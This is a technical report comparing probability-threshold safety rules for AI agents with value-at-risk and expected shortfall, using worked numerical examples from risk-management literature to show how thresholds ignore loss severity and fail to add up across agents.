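# Value-at-risk failures as counterexamples to probability-threshold caution in AI agents

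## Probability thresholds, value-at-risk and expected shortfall defined

A probability threshold is a safety rule of the form "the chance of a bad outcome must stay below δ", with δ a small number such as 5% or one in a million. Engineers have used such rules for decades in water management, electric power and other fields, and researchers have more recently proposed them for AI agents. One proposal limits the chance that a newly trained system is no better than the system it started from, and another blocks any action whose estimated chance of causing harm is too high. In finance, the same rule is called a limit on value-at-risk (VaR), a measure that banks adopted widely and regulators later gave a smaller role. Whether the objections to VaR also apply to cautious AI agents depends on what keeping the chance of catastrophe below δ guarantees about the catastrophe itself.

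### The threshold and the quantile

Let the loss L be a number for how bad an outcome is, positive for harm and negative for a gain. A probability threshold, which the optimisation literature calls a chance constraint, has two parameters, a loss limit c and a tolerated probability δ:

P(L > c) ≤ δ

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019), a review written with power grids in mind, traces the first optimisation problem of this type to 1958. Many safety rules concern an event rather than an amount, such as "the agent must not delete the database". These rules fit the same form if we set L to 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, and take c = 0.

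A designer may also want to rule out several harms at once. If each of three harms has a probability of at most 1%, the probability that at least one occurs is at most 3%, because it cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Geng and Xie also give an exact conversion to a single loss. If L is the largest amount by which any harm exceeds its own limit, a single threshold on L with c = 0 covers all the harms, so working with one loss does not reduce generality.

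In a hypothetical example, a company lets an AI agent run its order system for a week and counts the loss in thousands of dollars.

| Outcome | Loss L | Probability | P(L ≤ this loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders run more smoothly than before | −10 | 60% | 60% |
| No change | 0 | 25% | 85% |
| Some deliveries late | 5 | 8% | 93% |
| A day's orders lost | 20 | 4% | 97% |
| Customer records corrupted | 50 | 2% | 99% |
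| Customer data leaked | 200 | 1% | 100% |

On average the agent saves money: the expected loss is −1.8, a gain of $1,800 a week.

Value-at-risk at level 1−δ is the smallest number x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 1−δ. In statistical language it is the (1−δ) quantile of the loss. With δ = 5%, one reads down the last column to the first entry of 95% or more. That entry is 97%, in the row with a loss of 20, so VaR is 20. (Some authors call this the 95% VaR and others the 5% VaR. Much of the finance literature also counts profits as positive, which reverses the signs in its formulas.)

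P(L > c) ≤ δ holds exactly when VaR at level 1−δ is at most c, so the probability threshold and the limit on the quantile express the same condition.

1. If P(L > c) ≤ δ, then P(L ≤ c) ≥ 1−δ, so c belongs to the set of numbers whose smallest member is VaR, and VaR ≤ c.
2. If VaR ≤ c, then P(L ≤ c) ≥ P(L ≤ VaR) ≥ 1−δ, so P(L > c) ≤ δ.

The table illustrates this. For c = 20, the chance of a larger loss is 3%, which is within the 5% limit, and VaR is 20, which is within c. For c = 10, the chance of a larger loss is 7% and VaR is still 20, so the agent fails both tests. The result is standard. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) states that VaR limits and chance constraints are equivalent, and Geng and Xie remark that the connection is clear directly from the definition.

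*Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) derives the same correspondence for investment portfolios but writes the constraint with "at least c" instead of "more than c". The two versions differ only when some outcome has a loss of exactly c. In the table, with c = 20, the chance of losing more than 20 is 3%, whereas the chance of losing 20 or more is 7%. A designer who writes a threshold for an agent with a few discrete outcomes has to decide whether a loss exactly at the limit counts as a breach.

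A probability threshold is therefore a VaR limit expressed as a probability instead of an amount. Checking a threshold means fixing an amount c and computing the probability that losses exceed it, while calculating VaR means fixing the probability and computing the amount. Compliance guarantees that losses above c occur with probability at most δ, but accounting for the size of those losses requires a different measure.

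### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst δ share of cases. Many papers call it conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that VaR is the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases, while ES is the expected loss in those cases.

In the example, the worst 5% of cases consists of the data leak (1%), the corrupted records (2%) and half of the cases in which the company loses a day's orders (2% out of that row's 4%). The average is

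(1 × 200 + 2 × 50 + 2 × 20) / 5 = 340 / 5 = 68.

So the company's 5% VaR is $20,000 and its 5% expected shortfall is $68,000.

The definition of expected shortfall requires splitting the row with a loss of 20. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that, contrary to popular belief, expected shortfall is in general not the average of the outcomes beyond VaR. In the table, losses above 20 average 100 but make up only 3% of cases. Losses of 20 or more average about 54 and make up 7%, so neither group is the worst 5%. When the loss varies continuously, so that no single value has positive probability, all these averages coincide.

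Two other formulas give the same number. The first averages VaR over all levels from 1−δ up to 1. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that this average equals expected shortfall for any distribution with a finite average loss in the tail. Expected shortfall therefore changes smoothly as δ changes, whereas VaR can jump. In the example, VaR is 20 and expected shortfall is 100 at δ = 3%. Lowering δ to 2.9% raises VaR to 50 but raises expected shortfall only to about 101.7.

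The other formula turns expected shortfall into a small minimisation problem. Choose any number s and compute

s + E[max(L − s, 0)] / δ,

that is, s plus the average overshoot above s, divided by δ. The smallest value that any choice of s can produce is the expected shortfall. In the example s = 5 gives 74, s = 20 gives 68 and s = 50 gives 80, so the minimum is at s = 20, which is VaR. Sarykalin and colleagues credit the formula to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stan Uryasev. It is the reason why software can minimise expected shortfall without first having to locate the quantile.

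Because expected shortfall averages losses that are all at least as large as VaR, it is never smaller than VaR at the same level. Any policy with ES ≤ c therefore also satisfies P(L > c) ≤ δ. The reverse does not hold, since the agent in the table meets the threshold with c = 20 but has an expected shortfall of 68. A limit on expected shortfall is thus stricter than the threshold, and optimisers often use it in the threshold's place. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes it as the tightest convex inner approximation to a chance constraint. "Inner" means that every decision it permits also satisfies the threshold. "Convex" means that a blend of two permitted decisions is also permitted, which makes the best decision far easier to find.

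### Four axioms for a measure of risk

VaR and expected shortfall are two of many ways to summarize a distribution in one number. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that any such number should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In the list below, a "position" is anything that produces a loss or a gain, such as a bank's portfolio or an AI developer's policy or single deployed agent.

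- **Monotonicity.** If one position loses at least as much as another in every circumstance, its measured risk is at least as high.
- **Subadditivity.** The measured risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate measured risks.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every loss by the same positive factor multiplies the measured risk by that factor.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a fixed and certain amount to every loss adds the same amount to the measured risk.

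The last two are easy to check on the example. If all the amounts in the table double, VaR goes from 20 to 40 and expected shortfall from 68 to 136. If instead a fixed licence fee of 3 is added to the original amounts, VaR becomes 23 and expected shortfall 71.

Of the four axioms, subadditivity matters most in practice. Acerbi and Tasche give the case of a bank with several branches, each of which sets aside capital for its own risk. If the risk measure is subadditive, the regulator can be confident that the branches' combined capital is enough for the whole bank. An operator who gives each of ten agents its own risk budget needs the same assurance about their combined risk. Acerbi and Tasche proved in 2002 that expected shortfall satisfies all four axioms, for discrete as well as continuous losses. VaR satisfies all of them except subadditivity.

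How much this matters depends on whether one accepts the axioms, which are a proposal about what the word "risk" should mean. In 2001, Acerbi and Tasche declined to call an incoherent measure a risk measure. They were ready to consider other axioms, but thought that no sensible set could allow violations of subadditivity. Someone with a less strict view may still want to know what happens to an agent's overseers when subadditivity fails.

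### What the probability ranges over

So far P has stood for "the probability", with no explanation of its origin. For an AI agent, P can come from two quite different sources.

The outcome may be uncertain even when the policy and the environment are fixed. For example, a delivery robot with a known control program still meets pedestrians at random. Here P is a frequency, and a threshold of 5% means that at most about one run in twenty ends with a loss above c. Constrained reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward while keeping certain costs within limits, mostly uses this kind of probability. In *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024), for instance, the problem has one environment and one fixed list of cost functions, and the randomness is in the path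 the system takes through that environment.

Alternatively, the designers may not know which environment the agent is in, or whether the reward they wrote down matches what they want. The true reward is then fixed but unknown to them, and P measures their degree of belief, so a 5% probability that the reward is badly wrong does not mean that it is wrong on one day in twenty.

If an agent runs 100 times and each run independently has a 5% chance of catastrophe, at least one catastrophe is nearly certain (99.4%), and the expected number is five. If there is instead a 5% chance that the reward is wrong in a way that makes every run catastrophic, the expected number is still five, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 100. A probability threshold applied to any single run can't distinguish the two agents, because the chance of catastrophe is 5% for both.

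When both sorts of uncertainty are present, designers also have to choose how to combine them. Suppose they give three models of the environment weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the agent's chance of exceeding c is 1% under the first, 3% under the second and 9% under the third. The weighted average is 2.4%, so the agent satisfies a 5% threshold on average. If the designers require the threshold to hold under every model, the agent fails because its chance under the third model is 9%. It also fails if they require 95% confidence that its chance of exceeding c is at most 5%, because the models that meet this limit have only 90% of the weight.

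Geng and Xie call the every-model version an ambiguous chance constraint. They recommend it when the designer only partly knows the distribution, and note that it is generally harder to solve. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee* (2022) takes this approach. There too, the convex substitute for the threshold is a limit on expected shortfall, imposed for every distribution in the set. Whichever distribution a designer chooses, a probability threshold is still equivalent to a VaR limit under that distribution.

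### Why designers choose thresholds

A limit on average cost, the obvious alternative, can miss rare disasters because many good days offset them. The agent in the table, for example, has a negative expected loss. Montenegro and colleagues report that researchers in constrained reinforcement learning introduced chance constraints because expected cost may not reliably indicate safe behaviour in safety-critical settings.

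Thresholds are also easy to explain. A board member or regulator with no training in statistics can understand "at most a 1% chance of a data leak". Even Acerbi and Tasche, who criticize VaR, list simplicity and universality among its "formidable advantages". Thresholds also make systems easier to compare, since a probability has no units. Two laboratories that disagree about the dollar value of a leak can still agree on whether one occurred, and therefore on which of two agents leaks less often. Computing an expected shortfall, by contrast, requires putting a number on every outcome in the tail.

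Checking a threshold can be equally simple. A tester runs the agent many times and counts the runs that exceed c, without measuring by how much. If none of 299 independent runs exceeds c, the tester can reject, at the usual 5% significance level, the hypothesis that the true chance is 1% or more. Calculating the probability from a mathematical model is harder. Geng and Xie point out that the exact calculation is intractable in general, and that even simulation can require too much computation when there are many sources of randomness.

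Counting runs also accounts only for randomness in the outcomes. Testers score each run with the designers' reward and cost functions. If those functions are wrong, all 299 runs can pass and the designers learn nothing about the true reward.

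## Two mathematical flaws of a quantile limit, with numbers

Suppose a designer must choose between two policies for an agent, under the rule that the chance of any loss may not exceed 2%. In the notation above, δ = 2% and c = 0.

- Policy A gains 0.5 with probability 97% and loses 0.5 with probability 3%.
- Policy B gains 1 with probability 99% and loses 1,000 with probability 1%.

Policy A fails the limit because its chance of a loss is 3%, while Policy B passes because its chance is 1%. But A gains 0.47 per run on average and B loses 9.01, because B's loss, when it happens, is 2,000 times A's.

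### Blindness to severity

Expected shortfall at the same level reflects the size of the losses, which the threshold does not measure. In the worst 2% of cases, policy A always loses 0.5, so its expected shortfall is 0.5. For policy B, the worst 2% consists of the 1% of cases with a loss of 1,000 and another 1% with a gain of 1, so its expected shortfall is (1,000 − 1) / 2 = 499.5.

If B's bad outcome is a loss of M instead of 1,000, B's average result is 0.99 − M/100 and its expected shortfall is (M − 1)/2. Both get worse without bound as M grows, but the chance of a loss stays at 1%, so B still passes.

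| B's loss in the bad case | Chance of a loss | VaR at 98% | Average result | Expected shortfall at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | −1 | +0.89 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −1 | −9.01 | 499.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | −1 | −9,999.01 | 499,999.5 |

Raising the loss limit c doesn't help, because B's chance of exceeding any positive limit is at most 1%. Lowering δ to 0.5% would exclude B, but a policy that loses a million with probability 0.4% would still pass.

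The designer also has to choose a number when limiting expected shortfall. A limit of 0 would exclude both A and B. A limit of 0.5 would allow A, but would allow B only if the loss in its bad outcome is at most 2.

Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) give a financial version of the problem in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. Two portfolios are each worth 1,000 euros. In the worst 5% of cases, the first always loses exactly 100 euros, while the second loses 100 euros or more, with no maximum. Both have a VaR of 100 euros. They also describe "protection sellers", portfolios that, like Policy B, usually earn a small amount and very rarely lose a large one. An insurer that covers a single catastrophe is in a similar position. If the catastrophe has a probability below 5%, the portfolio's 5% VaR is negative, so by this measure it carries no risk.

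B's average result is negative, so checking the average would exclude it, but only because its ordinary gains are so small. If B gained 20 in its good cases instead of 1, it would earn 9.8 on average, pass the threshold, and still lose 1,000 about once in a hundred runs. A designer comparing two policies by hand may notice this, but an optimiser searching through many policies can select one like this even if nobody was looking for it.

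Severity matters less when breaches cannot differ much in size. If the rule concerns a single event that is always equally bad, the event's probability determines the expected harm. More generally, if no loss can exceed M, any policy that meets the threshold has an expected overshoot above c of at most δ × (M − c). With δ = 2%, c = 0 and M = 1,000, the bound is 20. The bound is useful only if someone knows M. A spending cap on an agent's account sets a maximum, but a credible maximum is much harder to state for leaked data or physical injury.

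### Two risks that pass separately and fail together

The other flaw appears when an operator combines risks. Suppose two agents fail independently, and each loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. At the 95% level each agent has a VaR of 0, because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. With δ = 5% and c = 0, the pair fails a threshold that each agent passes alone.

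Expected shortfall for one agent is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.16% in which both agents fail and another 4.84% in which only one does. Expected shortfall for the pair is therefore (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the separate figures.

The operator could instead run one agent with the stakes doubled:

| | Average loss | Chance of a loss | VaR at 95% | Expected shortfall at 5% |
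|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, each with 100 at stake | 8 | 7.84% | 100 | 103.2 |
| One agent with 200 at stake | 8 | 4% | 0 | 160 |

Both arrangements have the same average loss, but the threshold permits the concentrated one and forbids the spread-out one. Expected shortfall is lower for the spread-out arrangement.

Artzner and colleagues used an example with the same structure when they proposed their axioms. Option A pays its holder 1,000 if a share price ends above some high level, and option B pays 1,000 if it ends below some low level. Each event has a probability of 0.8%, and the traders measure VaR at 1%. A trader who sells two of option A, or two of option B, has a 99.2% chance of paying nothing, so the trader's VaR is minus the price received for the options. A trader who sells one of each has a 1.6% chance of having to pay 1,000, so the VaR is 1,000 less the price received.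 This trader can never owe more than 1,000, because the share price cannot end both high and low, whereas a trader who sells two of the same option may owe 2,000.

In the abstract of a talk on his work with Artzner and colleagues, David Heath drew two practical consequences: using VaR can discourage diversification, and it does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities.

Acerbi and colleagues give a case with bonds of two companies that never default together. Each bond repays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2%, and 100 otherwise, and costs its average repayment of 98.9. They calculate a 5% VaR of 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the two together, so someone who minimised VaR would put all the money into one company. Expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for both. The chance of default is exactly 5%, so VaR depends on how the quantile is defined. Under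 the definition in this report, VaR would be −1.1 for each bond, and the VaR of the two together would exceed the sum of their separate VaRs by even more.

In an extreme case, dividing a guaranteed loss among agents can reduce every agent's VaR to zero. Suppose 25 agents share a task, and every week exactly one of them, chosen at random, loses 100. Each agent has a 4% chance of a loss, so its VaR at the 95% level is 0, even though the operator loses 100 every week. The same is true of any loss whose possible outcomes can be divided into pieces with a probability below δ, each assigned to a different agent.

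Two agents are more likely than one to cause some harm, so to that extent the threshold gives the correct result for the pair. It is dangerous to infer that a group of agents is acceptable because each member is. According to Acerbi and colleagues, financial firms that could not calculate their total VaR commonly added up the figures from separate desks, which assumes that the total cannot exceed their sum.

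### Why expected shortfall is subadditive

Acerbi and Tasche's proof idea requires only a sorted list. With 100 weeks of records for two agents and δ = 5%, expected shortfall is the average loss over the five worst weeks.

1. Pick the five weeks in which the combined loss was largest.
2. The first agent's losses in those weeks add up to no more than its losses in its own five worst weeks, because no other five weeks can have a larger total.
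3. For the same reason, the second agent's losses in those weeks add up to no more than its own worst five.
4. The combined total is therefore at most the sum of the two separate totals. Dividing by five gives ES(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ES(L₁) + ES(L₂).

Suppose each agent loses 100 in four of the 100 weeks, never in the same week as the other. Expected shortfall is 80 for each agent and 100 for both together. VaR at 95% is the loss in the sixth-worst week, since 95 of the 100 weeks are no worse than that one. It is 0 for each agent but 100 for the combined record, which has eight bad weeks. The proof does not carry over to VaR because it compares totals over several weeks, while VaR is the loss in a single week.

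Moving from records to true probabilities takes some care because, if the loss distribution has jumps, the estimated quantile may not settle on one value however many weeks one observes. Acerbi and Tasche report that the average over the worst weeks still settles. The proof by Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori doesn't use samples. They give each outcome a weight between 0 and 1, with an average weight of δ. An agent's weighted loss is largest when the weights select its own worst cases, so weights that select the worst combined cases cannot make it larger.

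The weekly records also show that whether VaR is subadditive depends on how losses coincide. Actuarial Review's *In Praise of Value at Risk*, a column that defends VaR, explains that for any two non-trivial loss distributions and any level, some form of dependence between the losses makes VaR fail subadditivity. The construction pairs one risk's largest losses with the smallest of the other's large losses.

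For example, suppose each of two agents loses 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 in its six worst weeks out of 100 and nothing in the other 94. Each agent's VaR at 95% is 10. If both agents have the same bad weeks and their losses match, the combined losses are 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120, and VaR is 20, the sum of the individual VaRs. If the losses pair up in the opposite order, 10 with 60, 20 with 50 and so on, each combined loss is 70, and so is VaR. Expected shortfall is 40 for each agent, 80 for the pair when the losses match and 70 when they pair up in the opposite order.

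Actuarial Review calls this construction a "circus trick" because the dependence has to match one particular level. In the example, VaR at 99% is 50 for each agent and 70 for the pair in opposite order, so the violation disappears. Actuarial Review considers very skewed losses, such as a small chance of a large loss, more dangerous. The 4% agents and policy B have such losses and cause trouble without any special dependence.

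### When value-at-risk is subadditive

For elliptical distributions, both objections lose most of their force. In this family, which includes the Gaussian, location and spread fix the whole tail of every linear combination. VaR then has the form

VaR = m + k × s,

where m is the centre of the loss distribution, s is its spread and k depends only on δ and on the type of distribution. For a Gaussian at the 95% level, s is the standard deviation and k is 1.645. The centres of two losses simply add up. The spread of their sum is at most the sum of their spreads, with equality only when the two move in perfect step. Since k is positive whenever δ is below 50%, VaR is subadditive.

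For example, two independent Gaussian losses with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 each have a VaR of 16.4. Their sum has a standard deviation of 14.1 and a VaR of 23.3, less than the 32.9 from adding their separate VaRs. For a Gaussian loss, VaR is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, and expected shortfall is the mean plus 2.063 standard deviations. Two Gaussian policies with the same mean and VaR therefore have the same expected shortfall, so a VaR limit hides no difference in severity between them.

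Acerbi and colleagues observe that in a Gaussian world everything is proportional to the standard deviation, so VaR's subadditivity there is nothing special. The assumption is also demanding, because the losses must be jointly elliptical. It isn't enough for each loss to be Gaussian by itself, since the opposite-order pairing breaks subadditivity for Gaussian losses too. An elliptical loss is also symmetric, so a result 50 worse than the centre is as likely as one 50 better. The losses of an agent that usually saves a little money and occasionally destroys a database are far from symmetric.

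Financial returns are not Gaussian either, because extreme movements are too frequent. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2012), in *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity*, therefore study losses whose tails follow a power law, which means that the chance of losing more than x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α) for large x. The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The average loss is finite if α is greater than 1 and infinite if α is less than 1. They prove that when two losses jointly have such tails with α above 1, VaR is subadditive once δ is small enough, even if the losses depend on each other. (The theorem excludes the degenerate case in which the extremes of the two losses stay in a fixed proportion.)

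Whether VaR is subadditive for two independent risks with the same power-law tail depends on the tail index α. An extreme total usually comes from one very large loss, so adding the second risk roughly doubles the chance of exceeding any high level. To bring that chance back down to δ, the level has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is the ratio of the pair's VaR to that of one risk. Subadditivity allows a ratio of at most 2. The ratio is 1.26 at α = 3 and 2 at α = 1. At α = 0.5 it is 4, so the pair's VaR is twice the sum of the separate VaRs, which violates subadditivity.

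When losses have an infinite mean, spreading the risk can actually make matters worse. Actuarial Review credits Glyn Holton with the analogy that if one of several wells is poisoned, it is better to drink from one well than from a mixture of them all. Expected shortfall does not help with such losses, because the average over the tail is also infinite.

The theorem doesn't specify how small δ has to be. Daníelsson and colleagues give an example in which 1% is too large. Two independent assets each have Gaussian returns with a standard deviation of 1, and each has a 0.9% chance of an additional loss of 10. At the 1% level, VaR is 3.1 for each asset and 9.8 for the pair. When recalculated at 0.1%, VaR is about 11.2 for each asset and 12.3 for the pair, so the violation disappears.

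The 4% agents behave in the same way. Their VaR violates subadditivity exactly when δ is at least 4% and less than 7.84%. In both examples, the violation disappears once δ falls below the probability of the rare event. This helps little if someone approves agents by a threshold with c below the size of the harm. An agent whose chance of harm is above δ is rejected, so the approved agents are exactly those for which the violation can occur.

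### How small samples bring violations back

Even where the true VaR is subadditive, an estimate may not be. Daníelsson and colleagues simulated pairs of returns from Student-t distributions, a bell-shaped family with power-law tails in which the tail index equals a parameter called the degrees of freedom. They used indices from 1 to 4, correlations of 0 and 0.5, and samples of 300, 1,000 and 10,000 observations. For each combination they drew 10 million samples, read VaR directly off the sorted observations (a method that banks call historical simulation), and counted how often the estimate for the combined position exceeded the sum of the separate estimates. At the 1% level with a correlation of 0.5, violations occurred in the following shares of samples:

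| Tail index | 300 observations | 1,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.7% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 8.4% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0 |

For tail indices above 1, the violations disappear as the sample grows. They were rarer to begin with when returns were independent, with shares of 1.5%, 0.02% and zero at index 3. At index 1, where spreading a risk neither helps nor hurts, the share approaches one half as the sample grows.

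A larger sample does not help much if δ shrinks along with it. With index 3 and correlation 0.5, the violation rate was 7.8% for 300 observations at δ = 1%, 5.9% for 1,000 observations at 0.3%, and 4.6% for 10,000 observations at 0.03%. In each case only about three observations lie in the tail, so the estimated quantile depends largely on chance. Daníelsson and colleagues call this the tail coarseness problem. A developer who tests an agent 10,000 times against a tolerated probability of 1 in 3,000 has the same problem.

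Their remedy is to fit a power-law curve to a larger part of the tail and read the quantile off the curve. Fitting the curve to the 100 most extreme of 1,000 independent observations, with index 2 and δ = 1%, reduced the number of violations in 100,000 samples from 926 to 4. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 8,398 to 1,125. They also examined 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 stocks, with 5,000 daily returns for each stock. Historical simulation produced no violations at the 1% level, 12 at 0.5% and 410 at 0.1%. The fitted curve removed all 12 at 0.5% and left 59 or 89 at 0.1%, depending on how much of the tail they used.

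An earlier version of the paper, *Subadditivity re–examined* (2005), concluded that VaR is subadditive for most practical applications, so coherence alone does not justify a more complicated measure. The evidence from stock returns supports this conclusion fairly well. The conclusion transfers less easily to agents with a separate, rare failure mode, because a smooth curve fitted to ordinary bad days contains no information about a disaster that has not yet occurred.

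Expected shortfall estimated from the same sorted records never violates subadditivity, because Acerbi and Tasche's argument applies to samples of any size. The estimate can still be badly wrong, and its dependence on a few extreme observations is one of its practical drawbacks.

### Adding the tolerated probabilities

VaR fails to add up in these examples because the operator applies the same δ to the parts and to the whole. If the tolerated probabilities are added along with the loss limits, the combined limit always holds. Suppose

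P(L₁ > c₁) ≤ δ₁ and P(L₂ > c₂) ≤ δ₂.

Then

P(L₁ + L₂ > c₁ + c₂) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂.

The proof takes two steps.

1. If L₁ ≤ c₁ and L₂ ≤ c₂, then L₁ + L₂ ≤ c₁ + c₂. So whenever the total exceeds c₁ + c₂, at least one of the two losses exceeds its own limit.
2. The chance of this is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities (the union bound), and so at most δ₁ + δ₂.

The VaR of L₁ + L₂ at level 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ is at most the VaR of L₁ at level 1 − δ₁ plus the VaR of L₂ at level 1 − δ₂. This bound holds for any loss distributions and any dependence between the losses, and it extends to any number of risks.

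For the two 4% agents, the inequality bounds the combined chance of loss at 8%; the true chance is 7.84%. The bound is exact for the third trader in Artzner and colleagues' example (1.6%) and for the 25 agents who take turns losing 100 (100%). Heath's complaint that a firm cannot allocate VaR limits among its activities therefore applies only when every activity uses the firm's own δ. If the firm divides both δ and c among its activities, and each stays within its share, the firm stays within its total limit.

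The drawback is that each part needs a stricter limit. An operator who wants at most a 1% chance of any harm from ten agents must hold each of them to 0.1%. Demonstrating this at the usual 5% significance level takes 2,995 runs per agent without a failure, instead of the 299 needed for a 1% limit. If the agents fail independently, the 0.1% limit is barely stricter than necessary, because the exact requirement is 0.1005% each. If they all fail on the same occasions, a 1% limit for each would have been enough.

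When agents fail together, a quantile limit again ignores the size of the loss. Ten copies of policy B that fail independently have a 9.6% chance of at least one failure, so the group exceeds the 2% threshold. If the copies share a defect that makes them all fail at once, the chance of a loss is only 1% and the group passes, but the loss is 10,000. Expected shortfall at 2% is about 1,210 for the independent copies and 4,995 for those with the shared defect.

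## What an optimiser does under a probability threshold

So far the limit has only separated acceptable policies from unacceptable ones in an existing set. In training, the limit is set first, and an optimiser then searches for the policy with the highest reward among all those that satisfy it. Since a VaR limit doesn't restrict the size of losses beyond the quantile, the best permitted policy will have larger losses there whenever they bring even slightly more reward.

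### A shortcut whose damage the reward omits

Suppose an agent makes one choice between two actions. The safe action earns 10 and does no damage. The shortcut earns 1,000 and does damage D, which the reward omits. The agent may choose at random, so a policy is a number q, the probability of taking the shortcut, and the expected reward is

10 × (1 − q) + 1,000 × q = 10 + 990q.

The threshold P(damage > 0) ≤ 1% limits q to 1%. Since the reward rises with q, the best policy takes the shortcut exactly 1% of the time and earns 19.9, whatever the value of D.

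Now replace the threshold with a limit of 100 on the expected shortfall of the damage at δ = 1%. As long as q is at most 1%, all the damage falls within the worst 1% of cases, so the expected shortfall is qD / 0.01. This is at most 100 when q is at most 1/D. (The formula applies for D above 100. If D is 100 or less, the expected shortfall can never exceed 100, and the agent may take the shortcut every time.)

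| Damage D | Frequency under the threshold | Reward | Expected damage | Frequency under the ES limit | Reward | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 19.90 | 2 | 0.5% | 14.95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 19.90 | 10 | 0.1% | 10.99 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 19.90 | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 10.001 | 1 |

The threshold works like a fixed penalty. If the designer replaced it with a penalty of 990 for each use of the shortcut, the two actions would be equally good, and the 1% policy would again be among the best. This penalty stays at 990 whatever the value of D, but an operator who has to pay for the damage would want it to rise with D.

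The problem gets worse if the agent has several shortcuts to choose from. Suppose one earns 1,000 and does damage of 200, and another earns 1,001 and does damage of a million. Each use of either shortcut counts equally against the tolerated probability, so the best policy under the threshold uses only the second, which earns an average of 0.01 more per decision than using only the first. Under the limit on expected shortfall, the best policy uses the first instead, because the limit allows it 5,000 times as often as the second.

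An agent that meets many different situations can take the shortcut only in the 1% where it earns the most reward, without randomising. If the shortcut also does the most damage in those situations, the optimal policy commits all its breaches there.

### How a quantile limit makes the worst losses larger

In the shortcut problem, the reward omits the damage, but a quantile limit can also enlarge the worst losses of a decision-maker who cares about every loss. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows this for an investor who trades continuously until a fixed date. The investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth, and the utility function is concave, so each further dollar lost reduces utility by more than the one before. The market is complete, so the investor can choose any affordable pattern of final wealth across the possible states of the world.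 The VaR limit requires final wealth to reach a chosen floor with probability at least 1−δ.

Prices differ between states. A dollar that arrives only after a crash costs more today than an equally probable dollar that arrives in a boom, because investors need it more. In a hypothetical market with three outcomes, an investor with logarithmic utility has 100 to invest, the floor is 90 and δ is 1%:

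| Outcome | Probability | Price today of 1 in that outcome | Wealth with no limit | Wealth under the VaR limit | Wealth under a limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.72 | 125 | 109.5 | 109.5 |
| Poor | 9% | 0.225 | 40 | 90 | 84.5 |
| Disastrous | 1% | 0.055 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 38.4 |

Without the VaR limit, a logarithmic investor spends a share of wealth on each outcome equal to its probability, which means 90 on the good outcome, 9 on the poor one and 1 on the disaster. Dividing each amount by the outcome's price gives the wealth in the fourth column. The VaR limit forces the investor to raise wealth in the poor outcome to 90, which costs 20.25 instead of 9. The investor splits the remaining 79.75 between the good outcome and the disaster in the same 90 to 1 proportion as before. Spending on the disaster therefore falls from 1 to 0.88, and wealth in that outcome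 from 18.2 to 15.9.

Basak and Shapiro prove that optimal wealth has this shape for concave utility functions in general. If one lines up the states from cheapest to most expensive, there are three regions whenever the limit binds:

- In the cheap states, wealth follows the same kind of declining curve as with no limit, slightly lower.
- In the intermediate states, wealth stays exactly at the floor.
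- In the most expensive states, which have a total probability of exactly δ, wealth drops abruptly and continues along the lower curve.

The investor leaves the last group uninsured because insurance costs most there and partial insurance would not help meet the limit. The states in that group depend only on δ and market prices, so investors leave the same states uninsured regardless of their risk aversion. In the proof, the limit enters the investor's objective as a fixed bonus for finishing at or above the floor, which corresponds to the fixed fine in the shortcut problem.

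Basak and Shapiro also prove that, for a standard family of utility functions and normally distributed log prices, the expected size of extreme losses is at least as large with the VaR limit as without it. In their calculations, with a floor at 90% of initial wealth, δ between 1% and 5% and horizons from three months to a year, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. In the three-outcome market, the shortfall below the floor rises by about 3%. The direction of the change matters more to a regulator than its size, because the limit was meant to reduce such losses.

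The limit also changes how the investor trades before the final date. When the market has fallen so far that wealth may end either at the floor or well below it, an investor with a VaR limit holds more stock than one without, because a recovery would bring wealth back to the floor. In Basak and Shapiro's model of a whole market, this extra demand makes prices more volatile in downturns and less volatile in upturns. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg build on the same model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and find that VaR risk managers tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases.

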